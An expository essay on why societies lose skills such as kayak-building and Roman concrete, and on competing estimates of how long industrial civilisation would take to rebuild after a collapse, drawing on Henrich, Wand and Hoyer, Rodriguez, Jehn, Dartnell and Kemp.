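Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a decline in skill would make people give up a tool. A village whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 can practise more, eat something else or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues answer that some tools fail completely if one part is wrong. If nobody can make a good bowstring, people have no reason to keep making bows or arrows. Each account is plausible for some tools. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found that population size mattered much less when they defined complexity by how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another.

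### Experiments with arrowheads and fishing nets

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown contacts. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then had 15 turns to make one or the other. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each turn, players saw their companions' scores and could study one companion's method step by step.

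In an experiment described in Ed Yong's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (2013), small groups never improved the arrowheads, and their nets became simpler. Larger groups improved the arrowheads and kept the nets as good as the original. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, so the benefit of size may level off.

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. It compared the number of groups that gave up nets with the number expected if players in large groups behaved like players in small ones. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) objected that players in a group influence one another, and estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of making the arrowhead on the last turn. The last column below shows how often everyone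 in a group would make the arrowhead on the last turn if each player chose independently.

| Players in group | Number of groups | Groups in which nobody made a net on the last turn | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3% |

The results are close to what chance would produce. Large groups kept the harder skill, net-making, mainly because they were more likely to include at least one person who went on using it. Individual players in large groups were not significantly more likely to make nets. Group size still helped, but in a simpler way than in Henrich's process, where a skill survives because lucky improvements offset bad copies.

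By 2020, five experiments from four research teams had found that larger groups did better, according to Derex and Mesoudi. In several of them, players could combine ideas from different people, which Henrich's model leaves out. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite in an experiment with paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each newcomer saw one earlier plane, but not when newcomers saw two or four. Newcomers who saw more planes may have had too much to remember. All these tasks are short and artificial, so they can show that a larger group can protect a skill, but not how many people a real society needs to keep one.

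### When nobody needs a skill for a generation

The economists Shekhar Aiyar, Carl-Johan Dalgaard and Omer Moav (2008) offer the other main explanation in *Technological Progress and Regress in Pre-industrial Times*. A temporary fall in population or output makes some specialised techniques unprofitable. People stop using them and do not teach them to their children, so the techniques have been lost by the time demand returns.

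Suppose learning to use a potter's wheel and building a kiln take 500 days of work, and each pot made this way saves a tenth of a day. A potter who expects to sell 10,000 pots in a lifetime saves 1,000 days, so learning is worthwhile. If expected sales fall to 4,000, the wheel and kiln save only 400 days, and young potters shape their pots by hand instead. Forty years later, the last people who can use a wheel are dead. Sales may then recover to 10,000, but nobody is left to teach the skill.

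Bryan Ward-Perkins writes that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, after Roman rule ended, and did not take it up again for almost 300 years. A lack of customers seems to explain the gap, because few people had coins or lived in towns. Isolation can't explain it, because people crossed the Channel throughout and potters in Gaul went on using the wheel.

Archaeologists could sometimes tell the two explanations apart by looking at the last objects people made. The work should get gradually worse if copying errors destroyed the skill, but if demand disappeared, the objects should become rare while the last ones remain good. Bone tools in Tasmania became both rarer and cruder over several thousand years, according to Henrich, which fits copying errors better. Wheel-made pottery in Britain disappeared within a few decades, which fits a loss of demand.

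### The kayaks of the Polar Inuit

The best-known case of a skill lost and regained comes from the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, a few hundred people in north-west Greenland. In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich write that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older, most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, fishing spears called leisters, or the long entrance tunnels that keep snow houses warm. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island, in present-day Canada, reached them and taught them these skills again. The Polar Inuit's new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, rather than slim like those of western Greenland, so they clearly learned from the migrants.

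The return of the kayak is better documented than its loss. The British explorer John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats, so they had apparently lost the kayak before the epidemic is supposed to have struck. An earlier epidemic may have caused the loss, or demand may have fallen because the climate was cold and thick sea ice would have left less open water for kayaks. In either case, the loss was local, because other Inuit never stopped making kayaks.

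*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) uses the same people as evidence against Henrich's model, because they had complicated tools despite their small number. Ethnographers described most of those tools after the migrants had arrived, which weakens the argument. The paper's other example, the Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland, is stronger evidence. They numbered only 413 when a Danish expedition counted them in 1884, yet they had some of the most elaborate hunting equipment of any hunter-gatherers. A few hundred people can evidently maintain difficult skills for a long time, though they could still lose them if a single epidemic killed the experts.

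Some Pacific islanders also forgot how to build canoes. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although their ancestors must have arrived in seagoing canoes. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had lost the skill too, but by the mid-nineteenth century some were building canoes again. These were still too crude for voyages beyond the local islands.

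### Roman concrete

Roman builders made concrete from lime, lumps of rock and volcanic ash, which makes the mixture set even under water. They used it for harbours and for the dome of the Pantheon in Rome, finished around AD 128 and still the largest unreinforced concrete dome. They built Rome's last great concrete vaults in the early fourth century. Emperors then spent more elsewhere, especially in Constantinople, and nobody in the west could pay for such buildings after the empire broke up.

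Builders stopped pouring concrete in huge quantities for vaults and harbours, but they kept part of the craft. Medieval masons everywhere used lime mortar, and Byzantine builders added crushed brick, which has a similar effect to volcanic ash.

The basic recipe for concrete survived in a book by the Roman architect Vitruvius, who in the first century BC recommended two parts of ash to one of lime for work under water. Monks copied the text, and printers published it from 1486. But builders also needed a reason to use the recipe and a supply of suitable ash. In the 1750s, while building a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, the English engineer John Smeaton tested limes from different places and found that those containing clay set best under water. He mixed one of them with volcanic ash from Italy. His experiments led towards modern cement, so concrete returned through old texts, trade and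 new research, about 1,400 years after the last great vaults in Rome.

Readers had Vitruvius's proportions for centuries, but his account also seems to leave out part of the method. He tells builders to add water to the lime before mixing in the other ingredients. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Roman builders often mixed the lime in dry, so that it heated up when they added water and left small white lumps in the concrete. When cracks formed, water dissolved the lumps and refilled the cracks with new mineral. In the team's tests, cracks sealed this way within two weeks. In 2025 the team reported finding heaps of the dry mixture at an unfinished building site in Pompeii.

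### The gears of the Antikythera mechanism

In 1901 divers recovered a corroded bronze device from a ship that had sunk near the Greek island of Antikythera in about 60 BC. X-ray scans by Tony Freeth and colleagues (2006) revealed 30 surviving gears. The owner could turn a handle to follow the Sun and Moon through the zodiac and predict eclipses. One pair of gears reproduced the changing speed of the Moon. Nothing as complicated survives from the 1,400 years between the shipwreck and the astronomical clock that Richard of Wallingford designed for St Albans Abbey in England in the 1320s and 1330s.

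The true gap is probably shorter, because people melted down old bronze and this device survived only because it sank. Simple gearing never disappeared. A portable sundial from about AD 500 has a small geared calendar, the scholar al-Biruni described a very similar device around 1000, and a craftsman in Isfahan made a geared astrolabe in the 1220s. Greek skills may have reached medieval Europe through such instruments, but no one has traced a link to the first clocks. European clockmakers may have reinvented long gear trains.

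Written sources would have been little help. Cicero mentions bronze models of the heavens by Archimedes and Posidonius, but he describes what they showed, not how to build one. Only a few workshops can ever have made such models, so the skill could have disappeared everywhere if a few craftsmen died or lost a few rich customers.

Other skills that seem to have died out worldwide were also known to very few people. The Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire, a burning liquid that their ships sprayed at enemies, as a state secret. Greek fire fell out of use in the Middle Ages, and historians still do not know exactly what was in it.

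### How large a share of skills does a collapse destroy?

Nobody knows what share of a society's techniques disappears in a typical collapse. The cases above can't provide an estimate, because writers chose them for being surprising and rarely write about ordinary skills that survived. Far more skills continued without a break. After the western Roman Empire fell, people in its old provinces still ploughed, wove cloth, smelted iron and built boats.

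The existing datasets don't measure how often technical skills were lost. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compiled 573 rates of change in the size of objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses, which show how fast styles changed. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) found only three studies that compared how complicated a technology was in samples from different dates. One covered stone tools from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores over about 95,000 years, and found that the typical number of blows needed to make a tool had not changed.

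To measure the loss, researchers would have to list the techniques people used before a collapse, including ordinary ones, and look for each one afterwards. They would also have to separate local from worldwide losses. If 20 of 200 techniques vanished from a region but other peoples kept 19 of them, the local loss would be 10% and the worldwide loss 0.5%. Skills in stone, metal and fired clay would be the easiest to trace. Woodwork, cloth and medicine leave much less behind, so archaeologists often couldn't tell whether people had lost the skill or the evidence had rotted.

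## How long would it take to rebuild an industrial society from a lower level?

Most communities that lost a skill relearned it from people who had kept it. After a worldwide collapse there might be no one left to learn from, and no industrial society has ever collapsed and rebuilt itself without outside help. Researchers therefore start from how long farming, states and industry first took to develop, then guess how much faster or slower a second attempt would be. Their estimates range from about a century to more than 30,000 years.

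### Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan after the Second World War are the closest examples of an industrial society rebuilding from a lower level. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output per person fell by more than 60% in Germany between 1944 and 1946, and by about half in Japan between 1941 and 1945. Both countries passed their previous peaks around 1956, roughly ten years after the low point. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that the typical bombed Japanese city regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

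But both countries still had most of their engineers, teachers and officials, who are the hardest to replace. Japan had lost about 4% of its people and Germany up to a tenth. Much of the machinery also survived. The historian Werner Abelshauser calculated that western Germany had about a fifth more industrial plant in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had added more than bombing destroyed.

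Both countries also had help from abroad. American food shipments kept people alive in the first years. West Germany received about $1.4 billion from the Marshall Plan, and Japan roughly $2 billion in American aid. Undamaged countries sold them oil, cotton and iron ore and bought their exports. Ten years is therefore about the shortest recovery to expect, and only if the skilled people survive and the rest of the world can still provide aid and trade.

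### How fast did social complexity grow the first time?

The best evidence on the long rise from villages to large states comes from the Seshat databank. *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) used nine Seshat measures of social complexity: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money. It combined them into a single score, scaled from 0 to 1, that accounts for 77% of the variation in the nine measures.

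Regions became complex at very different dates, so Wand and Hoyer aligned the regions' histories before comparing them. Most scores fall into either a low group or a high group. They set a threshold between the two groups, and set year zero for each region at the first recorded century in which it crossed that threshold. If one region crossed in 2500 BC and another in AD 500, then year 500 is 2000 BC for the first and AD 1000 for the second. Of the 35 regions, 23 crossed the threshold. Wand and Hoyer dropped the other 12, including every region in Oceania and Australia.

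They then fitted one logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to all 23 histories:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(−c(t − d)))

Here t is the time since year zero, b is the low plateau, a + b is the high plateau, c sets how steeply the curve rises, and d is the midpoint. They estimate that the rise from one plateau to the other took about 2,500 years.

A logistic curve never quite touches its plateaus, so the length of the rise depends on where the researcher decides that it starts and stops. The time from a share p of the rise to a share 1 − p is

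(2/c) × ln((1 − p)/p)

The rise takes more than twice as long when measured from 1% to 99% as it does from 10% to 90%. Wand and Hoyer based their cut-offs on the uncertainty in the height of each plateau. The rise took 2,500 years with cut-offs three standard deviations from the plateaus, and 4,000 years with cut-offs one standard deviation away. When they timed 22 regions individually using three standard deviations, the average was 2,200 years.

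The curve fits the data well but predicts later centuries poorly. Wand and Hoyer scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A curve fitted to a random half of the data scored 0.81 on the other half. This is an easy test, because the two halves contain neighbouring centuries from the same regions. When they fitted the curve to earlier centuries and used it to predict the last ten, the score fell to 0.30.

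### Why an earlier version gave 800 years

In their first preprint, *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022), Wand and Hoyer put the growth period at about 800 years, with an upper bound of 1,200. They used an older release of the data, in which 18 of 30 regions crossed the threshold. They also split each region's history at conquests and other sharp political breaks, and kept only the segment in which it crossed the threshold.

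When Wand and Hoyer divided the newer data at major institutional changes, the average piece covered only about 500 years, which is too short to show a long rise. The curve in the preprint also rose only from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the 800 years cover roughly half the scale. The 800 years are therefore closer to the time a society took to grow while its political tradition continued, while the 2,500 years include conquests, crises and fresh starts.

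The longer figure is more useful for judging recovery because it includes setbacks. But estimates from the same databank have come out at 800, 2,500 and 4,000 years, largely because they use different windows and cut-offs. Wand and Hoyer themselves advise readers to treat 2,500 years as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Rebuilding may take longer than 2,500 years in a world with no complex societies left, because most of the 23 regions imported part of their complexity from neighbours or conquerors. The Kachi Plain in Pakistan lost complexity when the Indus cities declined after 1900 BC, and its score jumped again when the Persian Empire conquered it more than a thousand years later. Only Kachi and the middle Yellow River valley in China took longer than 4,000 years, and both were among the places where states first arose without an older neighbour to copy.

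The estimate also covers only regions that reached high complexity. The 12 that Wand and Hoyer dropped had not done so when their records ended, after about six centuries on average. They might have reached it later, and leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter.

### From foraging to industry in 5,000 years?

Nearly all of Seshat's data are from before 1850, so its measures don't extend beyond pre-industrial societies. In a 2024 blog post, Florian Jehn estimated how long the whole path from foraging to industry would take by adding together estimates for three stages. His total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

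| Stage | Jehn's estimate (years) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to established farming | 2,000 | The time before anyone tried to farm |
| Early farming to complex pre-industrial states | 2,500 | Millennia of village farming before complexity rose |
| Pre-industrial states to industry | 500 | Centuries in which Rome and China were complex but did not industrialise |

For the first stage, Jehn relies partly on the population downturns that Riris and colleagues found in radiocarbon dates. Jehn treats the length of a downturn as the time a society needed to move from a lower level of organisation to a higher one, but admits that the data do not show this directly. They don't support it indirectly either, because people who farmed before a downturn usually kept farming. Jehn also writes that recovery from most downturns took 100 to 500 years, but half of the downturns lasted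 98 years or less.

The mistake mainly affects Jehn's figure of 500 years for a partial setback. The 2,000-year figure has better support. In a 2011 review, the archaeologist Melinda Zeder found that people in the Near East took about that long to get from early attempts at cultivation to established farming.

The second stage uses Wand and Hoyer's 2,500 years, but they count from when complexity begins to rise, often long after farming began. They cite a study by Oana Borcan, Ola Olsson and Louis Putterman (2021), which found an average gap of 3,400 years between farming and the first states in places where states arose independently. The two periods overlap, so adding them would count some years twice. Still, getting from the first farms to a society like imperial Rome probably takes more than 2,500 years.

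For the last stage, Jehn looked at the share of people who worked in agriculture. It began to fall around 1500 in the first countries to industrialise, which gives 500 years of change, slow for the first 300 and rapid for the last 200. The starting date is a matter of judgement, and counting from 1750 would give about half as long. China later cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy technology from countries that already had it.

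All three figures measure how long a change took once it was under way, and leave out the time between changes. People in the Near East started farming around 9500 BC and Britain was industrialising by AD 1800, so getting from farming to industry took more than 11,000 years the first time. Jehn says the 5,000-year estimate assumes favourable conditions, and doubts that the first and last stages would happen as readily as the second. The range of 3,400 to 8,500 years comes from randomly varying Jehn's inputs, so it doesn't account for this doubt.

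### A century or 33,000 years?

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long industrialisation would take to start again. She published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. She assumed that farming would return within years and that industrialisation would then have the same chance of starting each year until it did. Her best guess for the average wait was 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. The average rises to 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did.

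The first of these figures contains an error. Rodriguez says she chose a curve under which half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by now. If farming is about 10,000 years old, that requires an average wait of 14,400 years, with a 90% range of about 740 to 43,000. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the method, since we can infer very little from a single industrial revolution about how long the next would take.

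Rodriguez then guessed the factor by which each thing inherited from the old society would speed up or slow down recovery, with 2 meaning twice as fast.

| Factor | Lowest guess | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and surviving equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
| Attitudes to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
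| All five multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her main estimate of 100 to 3,700 years. The same calculation with 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000.

Rodriguez's estimate is fast mainly because she assumes that institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for scientific method, would survive and make recovery five to ten times faster. She calls this very speculative. Without that factor, her main estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and at the slow end, rebuilding an industrial society would take longer than building the first one did. Her published range also leaves out the uncertainty in the average wait itself. Dividing the 30,000-year end of her original range by 2.7 gives about 11,000 years, three times her upper figure.

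### What survivors would start with

Jehn and Rodriguez both start with survivors who have returned to foraging. Only an extraordinary disaster could cause that, because two billion people practise subsistence farming today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

Even if farming stopped everywhere, people would probably invent it again. Communities in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America all began to grow crops independently. Rodriguez points out that they did so within a few thousand years of one another, after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. The usual explanation is that farming needs a mild, stable climate. Because all these cases happened in such a climate, they are good evidence that people will take up farming in similar conditions, but we can infer little from them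 about other climates.

Survivors would also have better plants than the first farmers, who needed many generations to turn wild grasses into wheat and maize. But someone would have to keep planting them. Maize can't scatter its own seed and would soon die out in an abandoned field. Seed banks could replace lost varieties for some decades, if people could reach them and knew how to use the seed.

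Surviving tools could save a great deal of time. A lathe needs an accurate screw to cut other accurate screws, and Rodriguez reports that making the first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. A survivor who found one in a workshop could use it to make more. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. This shows what one person can do with modern knowledge, but the machinist lived in a society that supplied the food and the scrap.

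Survivors would know that some things are possible, which can matter as much as knowing how to make them. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which medieval Europeans could have built centuries before they did. The same applies to handwashing to stop infection and treating diarrhoea with water, sugar and salt. Neither needs advanced equipment, but for most of history nobody knew why they worked.

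Books are a less certain advantage. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide and estimates that 80,000 of them are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Paper can last for centuries in dry air, but some of the 80,000 are in wetter parts of those countries, so fewer would keep their books that long. Readers would also lack the practical experience that books leave out, just as medieval readers of Vitruvius's recipe for concrete did.

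A society that kept farming, writing and metalwork would start far above the low plateau in Wand and Hoyer's data. Western Europe after Rome is a closer comparison than the first villages, and Britain industrialised about 1,300 years after the last western emperor lost his throne. But medieval Europeans borrowed heavily from Byzantium, the Islamic world and China, so they too recovered with help from other societies.

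### Was the industrial revolution a fluke?

Farming began in many places and industry in only one, but this comparison partly exaggerates how much less likely industry is to return. People in Mexico had no contact with farmers in the Near East, so they could invent farming independently. By 1800, ships connected most of the world, and British machines reached other countries within decades, before anyone else had time to industrialise independently.

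Some historians think that other societies came close to industrializing. Under China's Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), people used blast furnaces, printing, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machines. The number of registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. Chinese registers are a poor guide to population, but the population probably did grow. Government salt sales more than doubled between 995 and 1078, and people eat about the same amount of salt whether they are rich or poor. This population growth did not lead to lasting industrial growth, and by the late thirteenth century the Mongols had conquered all of China.

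Rodriguez describes three views of why Britain industrialised. Some scholars think a large market of people with money to spend was enough, in which case Rome or Song China could have industrialised with better luck. Others think a society also needed abundant natural resources, and a third group adds high wages, cheap energy and a culture that rewarded invention. Survivors could expect industry to return fairly soon if the first view is right, but might wait a very long time if the third is. One industrial revolution is too little evidence to choose between these views, and a near miss in China could support either expectation.

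### Could people industrialise without coal?

The most serious argument that industrialising again would take longer is that people have already burned the easiest coal to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and supervised Rodriguez's draft, considered the problem in a 2015 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* quotes his answer, "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

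Without fossil fuels, electricity would be easier to produce than intense heat. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell suggests that people could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels, and run trains and trams on the power. They would need intense heat to make iron, steel, brick, cement and glass. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace, and they need a sunny climate, so people would mostly have to burn wood or charcoal.

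Growing wood takes up land that people also need for food. According to an extract in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), a hectare of coppice (woodland that regrows from cut stumps) yields as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares of coppice, or between a fifth and almost half of Great Britain. By 1913 output had reached about 290 million tonnes, and replacing it would have taken more land than the whole island. Furnaces that need charcoal would require still more land, because much of the wood's energy is lost in making charcoal.

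Prices show that wood was already becoming scarce before industrialisation. As London grew, merchants had to fetch fuel from more distant woods, and Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021) reports that the price of firewood in the city tripled in real terms between 1550 and 1700.

The shortage would be less severe in a thinly populated country with large forests and fast rivers, and Dartnell suggests parts of Scandinavia or Canada. Sweden was one of the world's main iron exporters in the eighteenth century and made its iron with charcoal. Brazil still produces millions of tonnes of charcoal iron a year, largely from eucalyptus plantations. So an industrial society could make some iron without coal, but probably much less per person than Victorian Britain did.

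How much coal an industrial revolution needs is also in dispute. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* notes that some economic historians now play down the importance of coal and steam. It agrees that industry was growing well before steam engines mattered much, but argues that England turned to coal early on for heat. If that is right, good waterwheels could replace the early steam engines but would not solve Dartnell's main problem of supplying heat.

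### How much easy coal is left?

If society collapsed now, survivors would still have coal within easy reach, although Dartnell's argument assumes they would not. The University of Cambridge's *numbers, not adjectives* puts the remaining coal reserves at about a trillion tonnes and says that people have burned roughly a third of the known recoverable fossil fuels. A trillion tonnes would last 20,000 years at Britain's 1850 rate of production.

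Survivors could use only the coal they could dig up with simple equipment, but there is still a lot of it. Rodriguez's example is North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, an open-pit mine that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. She argues that people can mine surface coal without advanced technology. This is plausible for thick seams near the surface, although the Wyoming mine uses explosives and enormous machines to remove the rock above the coal. The mine is also more than a thousand kilometres from the sea, so survivors would need railways to move the coal unless they lived nearby.

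The date of the collapse therefore matters a great deal, because the world now burns around 9 billion tonnes of coal a year. At that rate, a trillion tonnes would last about 110 years. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should leave some easily accessible coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it. In a post that cited Dartnell's essay, MacAskill (2022) qualified his optimism about recovery with the words "unless we've used up all fossil fuels".

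MacAskill has also proposed buying a coal mine to close it. *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022) found the idea impractical. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion, including lost royalties and land restoration, and leases on US federal land require the holder to mine. One commenter guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would reduce the risk of industry never returning by only about 5%. Another suggested digging up some coal and storing it near water.

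### Metal from ruined cities

Metal ores have also declined in quality. The copper ore that American miners dug around 1900 averaged more than 2% copper, compared with about 0.5% today. People with picks and charcoal furnaces could extract little copper from such poor ore.

Survivors would seldom need to mine ore, because most of the metal is now in buildings, vehicles and wires. Industrialised countries have roughly 10 tonnes of iron and steel in use per person. If nine-tenths of the people in such a country died, each survivor would have about 100 tonnes, or more than 400 years of world production per person at today's rate. Scrap is also easier to use than ore. A smith can reforge a steel beam without a blast furnace, and scrap aluminium only has to be heated to 660 °C to melt, while extracting aluminium from ore takes a huge amount of electricity.

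Thin scrap steel left in the rain rusts away within decades, though large pieces can last far longer, and copper and aluminium corrode slowly. Scrap would therefore be most valuable to people who rebuilt within a few centuries, and a society that took 5,000 years would find much less usable iron. Even so, depleted metal ores are a weaker reason to doubt recovery than depleted coal, because metal that has already been mined, such as the steel in a wrecked car, can be reused, while burned coal is gone.

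### Farming in a warmer climate

Rodriguez became more pessimistic after she wrote her draft, mainly because of climate change. She thinks extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and could last for hundreds of thousands of years. *Numbers, not adjectives* estimates that burning all current reserves would raise temperatures to about 4 °C above the pre-industrial level, possibly more.

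MacAskill is less worried about warming. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes a passage in which he accepts that it would harm tropical farming, but expects temperate regions to suffer less and frozen land farther north to thaw. But he is discussing whether warming could destroy today's civilisation, and his answer relies partly on richer countries being able to adapt. Survivors of a collapse would be poor, and could not import grain after a failed harvest or easily get new crop varieties from a laboratory.

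Four degrees of warming would probably not prevent farming altogether, because farmers could move to the large areas still cool enough for wheat, potatoes or maize. But much of the newly thawed land in Canada and Siberia has thin, acidic or waterlogged soil, and harvests there might be too small to feed many miners, metalworkers and teachers as well as the farmers.

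## Do rates from past societies apply to a globally connected one?

Past collapses were regional, so survivors could usually get help from neighbours. Rates from those cases are a good guide to the future only if regions would still collapse separately.

### Old dangers and new ones

States still face conquest, civil war and failed harvests. *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Peace Magazine's review of Luke Kemp's book of the same name, reports Kemp's count that 50 of 202 states have disappeared since 1816, 35 of them violently. If all 202 existed in 1816, as the review says, about 0.14% ended each year. But 202 is close to the number of states today, many of which became independent only after 1945. If the average state on the list existed for 100 years of the period, the rate was 0.25% a year. Both rates are lower than the 0.34% a year for Ciliberti's empires, but not so low that the older figures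 are irrelevant.

Modern societies also have advantages that Rome and the Maya lacked. They can grow their populations by 2–3% a year, and they keep copies of books and seeds on every continent. Rich countries can send food to poor ones. The World Food Programme helped about 150 million people in 2023, but such aid depends on donors having food to spare.

Other changes make people more vulnerable. About 90% of the Roman Empire's people were farmers, compared with about a quarter of the world's workers today and 1–2% of workers in Britain and the United States. Rich countries' farms need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, often from abroad. Nuclear missiles could destroy cities on several continents in a day, whereas an ancient army could devastate only the places it reached.

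### Kemp's argument about inequality

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argues that the history of collapse is still relevant. He calls states and empires "Goliaths", after the giant David kills in the Bible, because they were large, violent and often fragile. In a Goliath, some people dominate others to control their labour and energy.

*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's magazine profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that let such hierarchies grow. Rulers needed goods they could see, store and seize, such as grain, and weapons that few others could obtain, such as bronze swords. Their subjects also had to live somewhere hard to leave, such as a river valley surrounded by desert.

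In Kemp's account, inequality then weakened the state. Rulers took more from their subjects, corruption spread, and elites fought over power and status. Eventually a drought, invasion or revolt brought down a society that might have survived the same shock earlier. One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in what is now Turkey, where people lived in houses of similar size for about 1,000 years. House sizes then diverged, and by one estimate inequality doubled within three centuries. People abandoned the settlement a few centuries later.

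Kemp also argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off. Most surviving accounts come from the elite, who had the most to lose. For example, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a text about Egypt after the Old Kingdom broke up, describes famine and war but gives more space to complaints about poor people becoming rich. Archaeologists have found that commoners' tombs became richer and more numerous. This is good evidence that some commoners gained, though it reveals little about people who could not afford a tomb.

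His main modern example is Somalia, where Mohamed Siad Barre's dictatorship fell in 1991 and no central government replaced it. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most indicators had also improved relative to those of neighbouring countries, although fewer children attended school. However, comparing the years before and after the collapse leaves out the famine of 1991–1992, which killed more than 200,000 people. Somalis abroad also sent home large sums of money, which they could not have done if the countries where they worked had collapsed too.

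The Roman evidence is weaker. Wismayer reports that by the end of the western empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. Willem Jongman and colleagues (2019) also found that health worsened under Rome, even though diets improved. They blamed mainly disease, which spread more easily as population and trade grew. People may therefore have grown taller afterwards more because population density fell than because oppressive rule ended.

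Kemp does not expect a global collapse to be so benign. The world has around 10,000 nuclear warheads, and more than half its people live in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Peace Magazine reports that he puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20–50%. He still thinks a "deep collapse" could discredit existing rulers and make room for democracy. In *The Cost of Greatness*, an otherwise favourable review, Kilian (2025) hopes that such a collapse would not involve nuclear war or four to five degrees of warming.

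### Objections to Kemp's account

In *Remember David*, Smaje (2026) agrees with much of Kemp's book but thinks it gives too much weight to grain. Kemp follows the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states grew up around cereals because tax collectors could easily see and measure the harvest, whereas root crops helped people escape taxation. Smaje points out that potatoes did not free the Irish poor in the nineteenth century, and that states can tax land or people without seeing a harvest. A simpler explanation is that cereals fed many people in a small area. Smaje also objects to Kemp's idealised picture of hunter-gatherers and to the idea that rulers were merely robbers.

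According to a review of *Goliath's Curse* excerpted on Book Marks, Kemp concedes that the first part of the book, which covers prehistory, contains a lot of educated guesswork. Archaeologists have to infer inequality from houses, graves and monuments, and a large temple may reflect shared belief as well as domination.

Peace Magazine accuses Kemp of exaggerating the harm that inequality did. The charge is fair for the historical cases, because almost every large state was very unequal. If inequality rose in most states, it would precede most collapses even if it had no effect. To test whether inequality contributes to collapse, researchers would need to compare states that faced similar shocks and check whether the more unequal ones collapsed more often.

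The same review says Kemp contradicts himself by calling the modern world "simply an intensification of the past" while expecting its collapse to be different. But the causes of collapse could stay the same while its consequences get worse. Elites might still weaken a state by fighting over power, as in Rome, but they could now do so in a country with nuclear weapons.

### Which past cases are comparable?

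Florian Jehn doubts that the long survival of hunter-gatherers is relevant to the risks a global society faces. The danger from an event depends on how often it happens and on how exposed and vulnerable people are. A solar storm could not hurt people without electrical equipment, but today it could cut off power and then supplies to farms. In a model that Jehn helped build, losing fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery would reduce crop yields by about 35–50% worldwide. Farmers could not quickly go back to ploughing with animals, because in places such as central Europe few people still know how.

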